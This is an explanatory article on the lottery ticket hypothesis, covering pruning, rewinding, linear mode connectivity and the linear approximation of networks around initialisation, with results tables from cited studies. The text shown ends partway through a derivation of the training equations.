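# The lottery ticket hypothesis and the linear approximation of neural networks around initialisation

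## Why large networks train well, and two proposed answers

The lottery ticket hypothesis is an attempt to explain why artificial neural networks, the adjustable mathematical functions behind modern image recognition and language models, train so well with far more adjustable numbers than they seem to need. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a large network, before any training, already contains a much smaller network, the "ticket", that could have learned the same task alone to the same accuracy. In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a version in which the tickets are the functions that a linear approximation of the large network can reach from its starting point, rather than smaller networks.

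### Networks, training and masks

A network is a function f(x, θ). The input x might be the 784 pixel values of a greyscale image of a handwritten digit. The parameters θ are a long list of numbers, most of them *weights*, which multiply the signals passing from one layer of units to the next. Each unit sums its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, often the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The last layer gives a score for each possible label.

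Lenet-300-100, a small network often used in pruning research, has 784 inputs, two inner layers of 300 and 100 units, and 10 outputs, one per digit. That makes 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 266,200 weights. The number of units in a layer is its *width*. Doubling the width of both inner layers would raise the total to 592,400 weights.

Training begins with *random initialisation*: a random number generator draws the starting parameters θ₀, usually from a distribution centred on zero. The *loss* L(θ) measures how badly the network's outputs match the correct labels, averaged over the training examples. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) then lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step it takes a handful of examples, computes the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter) and moves the parameters a little way downhill:

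θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. *Training accuracy* is the share of training examples that the network then labels correctly, and *test accuracy* is the share on examples it has never seen. A network *generalises* when its test accuracy comes close to its training accuracy.

A *mask* m is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight. Multiplying it into the weights entry by entry, written m ⊙ θ, keeps some weights and sets the others to zero, which amounts to cutting those connections. The result, f(x, m ⊙ θ), is a *subnetwork*. Lenet-300-100 has 2 to the power 266,200 subnetworks, which are the "tickets" in the lottery ticket hypothesis.

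### The puzzle of generalisation

A network is *overparameterised* when it has more parameters than training examples. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the situation in the usual terms: networks in practical use have many more parameters than examples, conventional wisdom holds that such models should generalise badly, and they generalise anyway. (Large language models are a partial exception. They train on so much text that many of them are not overparameterised at all, as Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out.)

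*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the theory behind the conventional wisdom. Every class of functions has a *capacity*, which is roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. If the capacity is small compared with the amount of data, then with high probability the training error is close to the true error for every function in the class at once, including whichever one training picks. The theory gives no such guarantee for a class with too much capacity, but it doesn't predict that such a class will generalise badly.

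An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) makes it hard to believe that SGD only reaches a small and simple part of what a big network can represent, an assumption that could otherwise rescue the standard account. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten categories, with a random one, and trained several standard networks on the result without changing the learning settings. The figures below are percentages from runs without any of the usual methods for discouraging overfitting.

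| Network | Parameters | Real labels: training | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

The Inception network, with about 33 parameters per training image, memorised 50,000 random labels perfectly. Because the labels were random, its test accuracy was no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. This high training accuracy is evidence that SGD can reach more than a simple set of functions, since such a set should have fitted random labels poorly. Only the labels differed between the runs with true and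 random labels, so no property of the network or the optimiser alone can explain why one generalised and the other did not.

*Regularisers*, which are techniques for reducing overfitting, improve test accuracy, but the small Inception network achieved most of its accuracy without them. It reached 89.05% on the test set with random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, and 85.75% with neither.

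Wilson thinks people make too much of all this. He shows the same behaviour in a polynomial of degree 150 whose higher powers carry heavier penalties: it fits simple data with a simple curve, and it can also fit pure noise. He adds that an old kind of bound handles such cases, because it asks how strongly one favoured a function beforehand and ignores how many functions were available. For a classifier h with training error R̂(h) on n examples, the true error R(h) satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

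R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

where P(h) is the weight that one gave to h before seeing the data. If short descriptions get high weight, a trained network that compresses into a small file earns a good guarantee however many parameters it has. Wilson cites a bound of this family that caps the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%.

Sterkenburg and colleagues distrust explanations based on the simplicity of an individual function, because how short a function's description is depends on the language used to describe it. The bound is a theorem and holds regardless, but it is only useful if training finds a function with high probability under P. Wilson says it is still an open question why larger networks seem more biased towards compressible functions. So even if the old theory can certify a good network after training, it doesn't explain why training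 a large network finds one.

### The puzzle of pruning

Pruning makes the size of these networks even more puzzling. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained a network, deleted the connections with the smallest weights, and trained the remaining ones a little further. This cut AlexNet from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million and VGG-16, another image network, from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet.

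The small network is big enough to do the job, and training it from the start would save computation, but at the time this generally didn't work well. Han and colleagues advised keeping the surviving weights from the first round of training, because gradient descent failed to find a good solution again after they re-initialised some of the layers. In an exception from 2019, Liu and colleagues pruned the image network VGG-19 by up to 80%, trained it from new random weights and matched the original accuracy. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this result. With much heavier pruning, networks trained from new random weights were well below the original accuracy.

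The gap has since narrowed but not closed. In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet50, a standard image network, at 90% sparsity (nine in ten weights set to zero). A method that alternates between training the full network and training the sparse one reached 74.68% accuracy on ImageNet. The same mask with fresh random weights reached 70.6%. Across the three methods they compared, using fresh random weights lowered accuracy by about two to five percentage points.

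### Two answers

Frankle and Carbin propose that the weights that survive pruning had lucky starting values. They trained networks on small image datasets, pruned them, and reset each surviving weight to its value at initialisation, repeating the cycle several times (iterative magnitude pruning). The resulting subnetworks, often a tenth to a fifth of the original size or less, trained as fast as the full network and as accurately. With the same mask (the pattern of surviving connections) but newly drawn weights, they no longer matched it. Frankle and Carbin called the successful subnetworks *winning tickets*. If they are right, a pruned network with new weights does badly because it has lost its lucky starting values, and a large network does well because it contains more subnetworks and is therefore more likely to contain a winning ticket. They also suggested that a large network might generalise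 well because it contains a simpler one. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) proposes rearranging a mask to suit a new random draw, on the hypothesis that the mask fails there because it no longer lines up with the solution that training will approach. If so, the luck would lie in the match between mask and weights rather than in the weights themselves.

The other answer starts from the fact that the weights of a very wide network need to change very little during training. The output adds up contributions from so many weights that a tiny change to each can change the output a great deal. If every weight stays near its starting value, we can replace the network with its linear approximation around those values, in which the output changes in proportion to each weight change. Training then selects one of the functions this approximation can produce, and fitting the data means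 solving linear equations with more unknowns than equations. There are usually infinitely many solutions, so the trained network depends on which one gradient descent reaches.

For ordinary linear models, Zhang and colleagues identified which exact fit SGD finds. If the weights start at zero, each step adds a multiple of a training input to them, so the final weights are a combination of training inputs. Only one exact fit has that form, and it's the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Such a fit can generalise well. Theirs had a test error of 1.2% on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, without any regulariser. Small weights can't be the whole reason, because preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform raised the size of the solution (the square root of that sum) from about 220 to 390 but halved the error to 0.6%. The linear answer therefore makes training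 easier to analyse but doesn't yet explain why the resulting function is a good one. It also lacks an explanation as direct as the lottery ticket hypothesis's for why pruned networks with fresh weights do worse. Finally, it assumes that the weights of realistically sized networks stay close to their initial values.

### Four claims

People often use "the lottery ticket hypothesis" for any of the following.

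- *The lottery ticket hypothesis*: a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from its original weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of steps.
- *The lottery ticket conjecture*: when SGD trains the full network, it seeks out such a well-initialised subnetwork and trains that.
- *The strong lottery ticket hypothesis*: a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without any training of its weights.
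- *The tangent-space reading*: the tickets are the functions that the network's linear approximation at initialisation can produce, and training selects one that fits the data.

Frankle and Carbin tested only the hypothesis and labelled the conjecture untested. Evidence for the hypothesis doesn't carry over to the conjecture, because training a subnetwork alone differs from training the full network, where every other weight also affects the output and hence the gradient. The same small set of weights need not matter most in both cases. Even the hypothesis needs a qualification for deeper networks. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports that iterative magnitude pruning finds winning tickets in these networks only if one resets the weights to the values they had slightly after initialisation.

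A subnetwork can train well without being accurate before training. *Double-Scoring* (2026) compares several ways of finding masks by measuring each subnetwork's accuracy at its random starting weights and again after training those weights with the mask fixed. Some methods found subnetworks that trained well but were not accurate beforehand. The paper's own method found subnetworks that were accurate both before and after training, so a subnetwork can have both properties, but researchers have to check for each separately.

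The tangent-space interpretation is even further from the lottery ticket hypothesis, because it doesn't depend on subnetworks. It could hold for a network that can't be pruned, and a network could contain winning tickets even if its linear approximation were very inaccurate.

### Selecting or building

The proposed answers bear on whether training selects from what initialisation supplies or builds something new. The lottery ticket conjecture and the tangent-space reading both lean towards selection, but they differ on what is selected. The lottery ticket hypothesis alone is compatible with either view, since a winning ticket still has to be trained, and that training might build a great deal.

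If training mostly selects among functions already present at initialisation, a bigger network is better because it contains more candidates, and one could in principle study them before training. Whether training selects functions or builds them gradually also matters for AI safety. Suppose a harmful function happens to fit the training data. If training selects, that function is a candidate from the first step, but if training builds functions gradually, it doesn't exist at first and someone might notice it taking shape.

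One of Gadhikar and colleagues' measurements gives a first hint that selection doesn't fully explain why sparse subnetworks train well. They found that the fresh random weights in their ResNet50 lacked the right pattern of plus and minus signs. With the learned mask, the learned signs and random magnitudes, the sparse network reached 74.88% accuracy, slightly above the 74.68% of the method that had produced the mask. The initial draw had not supplied those signs, since about half of them differed from the signs at initialisation, roughly as expected if the two were unrelated. Most of the flips happened within the first ten passes through the data. These sign changes don't rule out the tangent-space reading, because a weight that starts near zero can change sign without moving far. But they suggest that, in this network at least, much of what makes a sparse subnetwork trainable comes from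 early training.

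## How winning tickets are found, and what they show

Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets by first training and pruning the full network. Nobody has a reliable way to identify one in an untrained network.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

The procedure ranks weights by *magnitude*, which is their size regardless of sign.

1. Draw random starting weights θ₀, save a copy, and set every entry of the mask m to one.
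2. Train the network from m ⊙ θ₀ to completion, holding the masked weights at zero.
3. Among the surviving weights, find the fraction p with the smallest trained magnitudes (usually 20%) and set their mask entries to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved values in θ₀.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the mask is sparse enough.
6. Train m ⊙ θ₀ once more and compare its test accuracy with the full network's.

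Each round removes a fraction p of the remaining weights, so (1 − p)ⁱ of the original weights remain after i rounds. With p = 0.2, that is 80% after one round, 51.2% after three, 21.0% after seven and 10.7% after ten. Each round produces a candidate, and *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) defines the winning ticket as the sparsest candidate that still matches the full network within a chosen margin.

Iterative pruning is a slow way to get a small network. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, count 11 rounds to reach roughly 90% sparsity. At 160 passes through the training data per round, that makes 1,760 passes. Frankle and Carbin also found winning tickets by pruning to the target in a single round ("one-shot" pruning), but they found smaller ones with iterative pruning.

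### Frankle and Carbin's experiments

Frankle and Carbin tested Lenet-300-100 on MNIST and five networks on CIFAR-10. Three of the five, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, were small convolutional networks, which slide the same small sets of weights across the whole image. They had 4.3, 2.4 and 1.7 million weights respectively. The other two were deeper. One was VGG-19, with 20 million weights, and the other was a residual network, which has shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers, with about 270,000. To compare learning speeds in the smaller networks, they recorded the training step at which the loss on held-out validation data was lowest.

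In Lenet, the subnetwork with 21% of the weights left reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. Test accuracy peaked with 13.5% left, a little over 0.3 percentage points above the full network, and fell back to the full network's level with 3.6% left, which is fewer than 10,000 weights. The convolutional networks showed the same pattern more strongly. At best, their tickets learned 2.5 to 3.5 times faster than the full networks and were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate. The tickets were still more accurate on the test set at the end of training, when nearly all the networks labelled every training image correctly, so they generalised better as well as learning faster.

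As a control, Frankle and Carbin redrew the initial weights of each of five winning tickets three times. For Lenet, they report that the redrawn networks fell below the original accuracy once only 21.1% of the weights remained, while the winning tickets did not until only 2.9% remained. At 21%, the winning ticket learned 2.51 times faster than the redrawn network and was half a percentage point more accurate, which is a lot on MNIST, where the full network gets about 98% right.

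The control gave less clear results in Conv-2 and Conv-4, where moderately pruned networks with newly initialised weights matched or exceeded the original network's accuracy. So the mask can help by itself, and the original starting values become necessary only when few weights are left.

### Existence is not discovery

These results support the lottery ticket hypothesis for the networks tested. They show more than ordinary pruning does, because a pruned network that keeps its trained weights shows only that a sparse network can *represent* a good solution.

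Winning-ticket experiments don't settle the lottery ticket conjecture, which holds that training concentrates on one subnetwork from the first step. Magnitude pruning builds the mask from the weights that are large at the end of training, so the mask doesn't show whether training relied on them from the start. If it did, pruning would recover that subnetwork. But if training used all the weights for a long time and only gradually came to depend on a few, pruning would still return a mask, and the subnetwork might still train well alone.

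Frankle and Carbin tested one simple explanation, that the ticket's starting values were already close to their trained ones, but found that the winning ticket's weights moved further during training than the other weights did. Pruning by final magnitude would tend to produce this pattern even if gradient descent did not single out the ticket, because a weight that starts near zero and ends up large must have moved a long way.

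### Failure on larger networks, and rewinding

The procedure failed on the deeper networks at the usual learning rate of 0.1, where the pruned VGG-19 did no better with its original weights than with fresh ones. At 0.01, subnetworks with as few as 3.5% of the weights stayed within one percentage point of the full network's accuracy. Frankle and Carbin also found winning tickets in VGG-19 at 0.1 by using *warmup*, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, in this case over the first 10,000 steps. In the residual network, the best tickets at 0.01 reached 89.5% accuracy, while the full network reached 90.5% at 0.1. Warmup to a rate of 0.03 closed that gap, but no setting they tried produced winning tickets in the residual network at 0.1.

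Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) repeated the test more widely in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They also point out that the network the earlier paper called "Resnet-18" was actually ResNet-20. The table gives test accuracy in percent when every surviving weight is reset to its initial value.

| Network and dataset | Full network | Pruned, original weights | Same mask, fresh weights | Random mask |
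|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet, MNIST | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| VGG-16 with warmup, CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 |

In the last three rows, the original weights give almost no advantage. If the lottery ticket hypothesis is about the initial draw of weights, the method meant to support it clearly fails in these cases, though another method might still find winning tickets there.

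A small change, called *rewinding* to step k, fixes this. After each round of pruning, the surviving weights are reset to θₖ, their values after the full network has trained for k steps, instead of their values at initialisation. ResNet-20 needed a k of about 500, out of 63,000 training steps, for its heavily pruned subnetworks to match the full network. VGG-16 needed about 1,000 steps, and ResNet-50 needed 5 passes through ImageNet, about 5.5% of training.

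Frankle and colleagues stopped calling these subnetworks "winning tickets" and called them "matching" instead, because their weights are no longer random and so they haven't won a lottery at initialisation. Later papers mostly use "winning ticket" both for these and for subnetworks that start from random weights, which obscures how much the claim has changed. In the larger networks, the experiments find a subnetwork of a network that has already trained a little with all its weights.

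### Linear mode connectivity

Why should a few hundred steps matter so much? Frankle and colleagues looked for something that changes in the network over that period. SGD is random even when the starting weights are fixed, because it takes the training examples in a random order and often crops or flips them at random. Two runs from the same start therefore end at different weights, W₁ and W₂. To see whether the difference matters, one can walk in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the error E along the way. The *error barrier* is

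max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)], with α between 0 and 1.

If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are *linearly mode connected*, meaning that they lie in the same low-error region and every mixture of them works about as well as they do. A large barrier means that the runs reached separate solutions, even if both are equally accurate.

The *instability test* applies this at different points in training. Researchers train a network for k steps, make two copies, and finish training each with a different random order of the training data and different random image alterations. They then measure the barrier between the two trained networks. Frankle and colleagues called the network *stable* at step k if the barrier, averaged over nine pairings, was below 2 percentage points.

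Only Lenet was stable at initialisation. In every other network, the error halfway between the weights of two runs rose to the level of random guessing. But all of them became stable fairly early in training, and the subnetworks found by iterative magnitude pruning generally did so before the full networks.

| Network and dataset | Full network stable from | Pruned subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|
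| Lenet, MNIST | initialisation | initialisation |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% of training | 0.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% | 3.5% |

The results barely changed when the researchers gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run whatever the value of k, so later copies do not seem to drift apart less merely because they have less time left.

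At the heaviest levels of pruning, the subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable. LeNet was stable at initialisation and had winning tickets there. Lowering the learning rate or adding warmup, the same changes that had produced winning tickets in 2018, made ResNet-20 and VGG-16 subnetworks stable at initialisation. In the standard versions of these two networks, subnetworks became stable at about the same rewinding step as they began to match the full network's accuracy.

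This is a good predictor, but it's a correlation and holds only in a limited range. In ResNet-20, the two moments coincided when between 51.2% and 13.4% of the weights remained. With more than 80% left, even randomly pruned networks could match the full network, presumably because the remaining weights still allow many good solutions. Below 13.4%, none of the rewinding steps tested was enough.

### Learning rates and random tickets

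Ma and colleagues argue that many early winning tickets only had to match a poorly trained network. They retrained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.005. After 78 passes through the data, as in the original experiments, the full network reached 88.0% accuracy, the ticket 87.1% and the same mask with fresh weights 80.3%. After 160 passes, the figures were 89.6%, 87.4% and 82.9%, so the gap between the full network and the ticket widened from 0.9 to 2.2 points. A full network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 reached 92.3%.

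They therefore proposed a stricter definition. On CIFAR-10, a "jackpot" ticket must come within half a percentage point of the best accuracy that the full network can reach at a well-chosen learning rate. It must also beat the same mask with fresh weights by more than half a point, whatever learning rate is used for the fresh weights, and clearly beat a narrower unpruned network with the same number of weights. Across several residual networks, VGG-16 and MobileNet-v1, on four datasets, they found no clear jackpot ticket. ResNet-20 tickets weren't accurate enough. VGG-16 tickets were, but so was the same mask with fresh weights. When tickets only had to match a full network trained at the same learning rate, most networks had them on the two CIFAR datasets, but none did on Tiny-ImageNet or ImageNet.

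Ma and colleagues also propose an explanation for why small learning rates favour tickets. They counted how many of the largest 10% of a subnetwork's weights before training were still in the largest 10% afterwards. At a small learning rate the overlap was greater than chance, so large initial weights tended to stay large. At a higher rate the overlap could disappear, and then the original weights had no advantage over newly sampled ones. If they're right, tickets at initialisation appear when training preserves more of the initial weights.

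Their criticism applies to weights reset to initialisation. They treated rewinding as a separate technique and found that it consistently improved accuracy. Frankle and colleagues trained their standard ResNet-20 with a learning rate of 0.1 for about 160 passes through the data, which meets Ma's standard for proper training. With rewinding, it had matching subnetworks at 16.8% of the weights. I think the critics are right about tickets at initialisation in well-trained larger networks, but their criticism doesn't apply to rewound tickets.

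*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) says the evidence shows that the phenomenon occurs broadly, but doubts its practical use because finding a ticket before training remains so hard. It quotes Frankle himself as saying he no longer thinks people should work on lottery tickets as a research area.

Another challenge came from *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020), which set in advance the share of weights to remove from each layer, without looking at any data, and then chose the individual weights at random. These "random tickets" performed as well as or better than those found by existing methods of pruning at initialisation. For those methods, the choice of individual weights seems to add little beyond the number kept in each layer. This doesn't apply to all tickets, because a method that uses partly trained weights passed the same paper's checks.

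*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* takes up the problem of finding tickets early without the repeated training. It searches for a mask near initialisation, using criteria inspired by knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The paper reports that its tickets pass sanity checks from earlier work and that its criteria do better than existing ones when pruning early in training. So good tickets don't depend on iterative magnitude pruning in particular. (Some methods choose the mask with the tangent kernel instead.)

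### What the mask contributes

Rewinding applies a mask from the end of training to weights from near the beginning, and it is not obvious why this helps. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied what the mask contributes, using residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A mask confines training to a flat slice of that space, where the removed weights are all zero. Paul and colleagues found that when a round of pruning succeeds, the new slice still passes through the low-error region around the previous round's solution, and retraining ends up in that region. In their heavily pruned networks, successive solutions were linearly connected when they matched the full network's accuracy and separated by a barrier when they didn't. The mask therefore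 picks out a slice known to contain a good solution, because the denser network has just found one close to that slice.

That doesn't yet explain how SGD gets there from the rewound weights. Paul and colleagues compared pruning the weights at the rewinding step with randomly disturbing them by the same amount. When that step was late enough to give winning tickets, training returned to the same connected region after either change. By then, SGD is robust enough that removing some weights doesn't send it to a different region.

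They also worked out why one has to prune gradually. Near a trained solution, the error is roughly a bowl with curvature λᵢ in direction i. If one tolerates an increase in error of ε, one can move a distance rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ) in that direction. Pruning moves the network a distance R away from the solution. Treating the slice as randomly oriented, their condition for it to meet the low-error region amounts to

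f < (1/D) Σᵢ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

where f is the fraction of weights removed in this round and D is the number present before it. A flat direction, with rᵢ much larger than R, adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a steep one adds almost nothing. The limit is therefore roughly the share of directions that are flat. As the network gets sparser the bowl gets steeper, and each round can safely remove less. The formula predicted well when random pruning would fail. Magnitude pruning did slightly better than predicted, because the smallest weights tend to lie along flatter directions.

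Retraining between rounds then produces new small weights to remove. Continuing to train at a low learning rate doesn't do this, and failed to reach the same sparsities. When Paul and colleagues adjusted the pruned fraction to the shape of the bowl, they needed 7 rounds instead of 11 in one CIFAR-100 example.

This account nearly reverses the lottery ticket conjecture, which holds that the full network does well because it contains a good ticket. In this account, training the full network reaches a good region first, and the ticket does well because its mask leads training back to that region.

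*Sparse Training from Random Initialization* supports this by measuring how similar the resulting networks are. Five networks trained from one ResNet20 ticket on CIFAR-10, with different data orders, disagreed with each other on only 3.5% of test images, compared with 9.3% for five networks pruned independently. A ticket seems largely to relearn one particular solution, as Evci and colleagues suggested in 2022.

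The two papers differ on how far the connection extends. On ImageNet, Paul and colleagues found barriers between the least and the most heavily pruned of their matching solutions, although each solution was connected to the next. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* reports only a small barrier between the full network and a 90% sparse ticket, after correcting for the way averaging weights shrinks the variation in the hidden units' signals. The correction is reasonable, but the networks along the line are then no longer plain averages of the two ends.

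### Fitting a mask to new weights

If a mask identifies a region, we should be able to reuse it from another random start by finding the corresponding region there. This is difficult because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can compute the same function with their units in different orders, and a mask made for one order removes the wrong connections in the other.

*Sparse Training from Random Initialization* tests this by training two full networks, A and B, from different random weights. It matches each unit in A to a unit in B with similar activity on the training data, and reorders A's mask accordingly. It then rewinds B to an early point in its own training and trains it with the reordered mask. These are the test accuracies, in percent, at 90% sparsity with rewinding to the 25th pass through the data:

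| Network and dataset | A's mask on A | Reordered mask on B | Original mask on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.43 | 89.97 | 88.78 |
| ResNet20, 16 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 96.19 | 96.11 | 95.66 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 70.74 | 66.37 | 64.77 |

Reordering recovers most of the lost accuracy in the very wide network, but only about a quarter on ImageNet. The paper attributes the remaining gap to imperfect matching. This is plausible, because the matching is an approximation that improves with width, but nobody has shown that a perfect match would close the gap. Here too, the mask needs to be applied to weights that have already trained a little. When B starts from its initial weights, reordering hardly helps, raising accuracy in the ordinary ResNet20 from 88.47% to 88.59%.

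### Signs and early features

Other work looks at the surviving weights themselves. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, 2019) found that a ticket with redrawn weights still trains well if the new weights keep the original signs. They also found that applying a mask acts like a form of training, and that some masks make an untrained network perform far better than chance. In Gadhikar and colleagues' ResNet50, the useful signs came mostly from early training, not from the initial draw. This fits the wider pattern that small networks have tickets at initialisation, while larger ones have them only after rewinding.

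Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, built a network small enough to check what the signs of the weights might be doing. It has one hidden layer and learns whether a logical formula is true. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring four variables to be true, and it is true if at least one clause is. After training, rewriting each hidden unit's incoming weights in terms of the original variables shows what the unit detects. For example, a unit with positive weights on all four variables of a clause detects that clause. Units that count against the answer have one positive and three negative weights instead.

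Bebchuk and Shavit then checked how many of these four signs were already right before training. They kept half the weights in a 32-unit layer, chosen either at random or by ranking the weights of a trained full network by their estimated effect on the loss, not by magnitude. The last column shows how many of each network's final detectors started with at most one wrong sign.

| Network | Test accuracy | Detectors that started close |
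|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 73.6% | 54.6% |
| Ticket, initial weights | 76.7% | 69.3% |
| Ticket, rewound to the 10th pass | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Full network | 77.1% | 59.4% |

The ticket's advantage is that its near-detectors are in places where training will finish them. It doesn't have more of them overall, since about 37% of all unit-clause pairings started close under either mask. Some near-detectors are never finished, because several clauses can compete for one unit and training tends to drop candidates on crowded units. The ticket also doesn't fix exactly where each detector goes. A ticket trained from its initial weights recovered only 53% of the full network's detectors on the same units, against 20% for a random mask, and often rebuilt a missing one on another unit.

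In this network, at least, a ticket is a set of partly formed features that can develop without interfering with each other. But the full network reached the highest accuracy in the table even though fewer of its detectors started close, so a good starting position seems to matter most when a network has few spare weights. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claim to small networks that compute logical formulas, and it is unknown whether image or language models have anything comparable.

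## The linear approximation and the functions it can reach

Wentworth's version of the lottery ticket hypothesis replaces subnetworks with the functions that a linear approximation of the whole network can produce.

### Linearising a network

Fix an input x and treat the network's output as a function of its parameters alone. Suppose the parameters move in a straight line from θ₀ to θ, and let g(s) be the output after a share s of the way, so that g(0) = f(x, θ₀) and g(1) = f(x, θ). If the output kept changing at its initial rate, it would end at g(0) + g′(0). By the chain rule, that initial rate is ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀): multiply each parameter's change by the slope of the output with respect to that parameter, then add up the results. (Here ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss.) This gives the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around θ₀:

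f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The *linearised network* is the model we get by training f_lin in place of f. Where f is smooth, the error of the expansion is ½g″(s) for some s between 0 and 1. For small parameter changes, this error shrinks roughly with the square of the change.

The linearised network is linear in its parameters but usually not in its input, as Lee, Xiao and colleagues point out in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019). Both f(x, θ₀) and the slopes come from the full network with its ReLUs, so they can be complicated functions of x. By contrast, a network of several layers without ReLUs is linear in its input but not in its parameters, because the weights of different layers multiply each other.

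### A network with two parameters

The smallest useful example has one hidden unit:

f(x; a, b) = a · ReLU(x − b)

The output is zero up to x = b and then rises with slope a. Let training start at a = 1 and b = 0, where the network computes ReLU(x). The slope of the output with respect to a is ReLU(x). The slope with respect to b is −1[x > 0], where 1[x > 0] equals one for positive x and zero otherwise, because raising b a little lowers the output by the same amount at every positive x. Writing Δa and Δb for the parameter changes, we get

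f_lin(x) = (1 + Δa) · ReLU(x) − Δb · 1[x > 0]

For positive x this is a straight line with any slope and intercept we choose, and everywhere else it is zero. Changing b now creates a jump at x = 0 instead of moving the bend, and the real network can't produce a jump for any a and b.

Suppose the training data are the points (1, 0.5) and (2, 1.5). The linearised network fits them if

(1 + Δa) − Δb = 0.5
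2(1 + Δa) − Δb = 1.5

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 1 + Δa = 1, so Δa = 0 and Δb = 0.5. The real network also fits both points with these values, a = 1 and b = 0.5, but the two models disagree between the old bend and the new one. At x = 0.25, the linearised network gives 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, while the real one gives 0.

To the right of both bends, the real network computes (1 + Δa)(x − Δb), and the expansion omits only the product −Δa · Δb. That product is zero here because a didn't change, so the whole error comes from inputs that the moving bend has passed over. If we trained only a, the approximation would be exact, and Lee and colleagues note that the same is true of any network in which only the last layer trains.

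The linearised network cannot fit the point (−1, 1). Both slopes and the initial output are zero at x = −1, so it gives 0 there whatever Δa and Δb are. The real network fits the point with a = 1 and b = −2, since ReLU(−1 + 2) = 1.

A network that can represent a point may still fail to learn it. If (−1, 1) were the only training example, the real network would fail to learn it too, because both slopes are zero there and gradient descent would never move the parameters. But if we add the points (1, 3) and (2, 4), which the real network also fits with a = 1 and b = −2, training on them lowers b. Once b drops below −1, the unit responds at x = −1 and the point (−1, 1) begins to affect training. With small enough steps, the real network then fits all three points. In the linearised network, the slopes at x = −1 stay at zero, so training on the other two points can't change the output there.

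### The parameter tangent space and the training equations

The *parameter tangent space* at θ₀ is the set of all functions f_lin(x, θ₀ + Δθ) that we get by varying the parameter change Δθ. Each is the initial function plus a weighted sum of the output's derivatives with respect to each parameter, taken at θ₀ as functions of x. In the example, these derivatives are ReLU(x) and −1[x > 0].

Δθ can be arbitrarily large, so the tangent space contains functions very different from the initial network's function. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) draw the real network's functions as a curved surface and the tangent space as a flat surface touching it at the initial function.

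To fit a training example (xᵢ, yᵢ) exactly, the linearised network must satisfy

∇f(xᵢ, θ₀) · Δθ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ₀)

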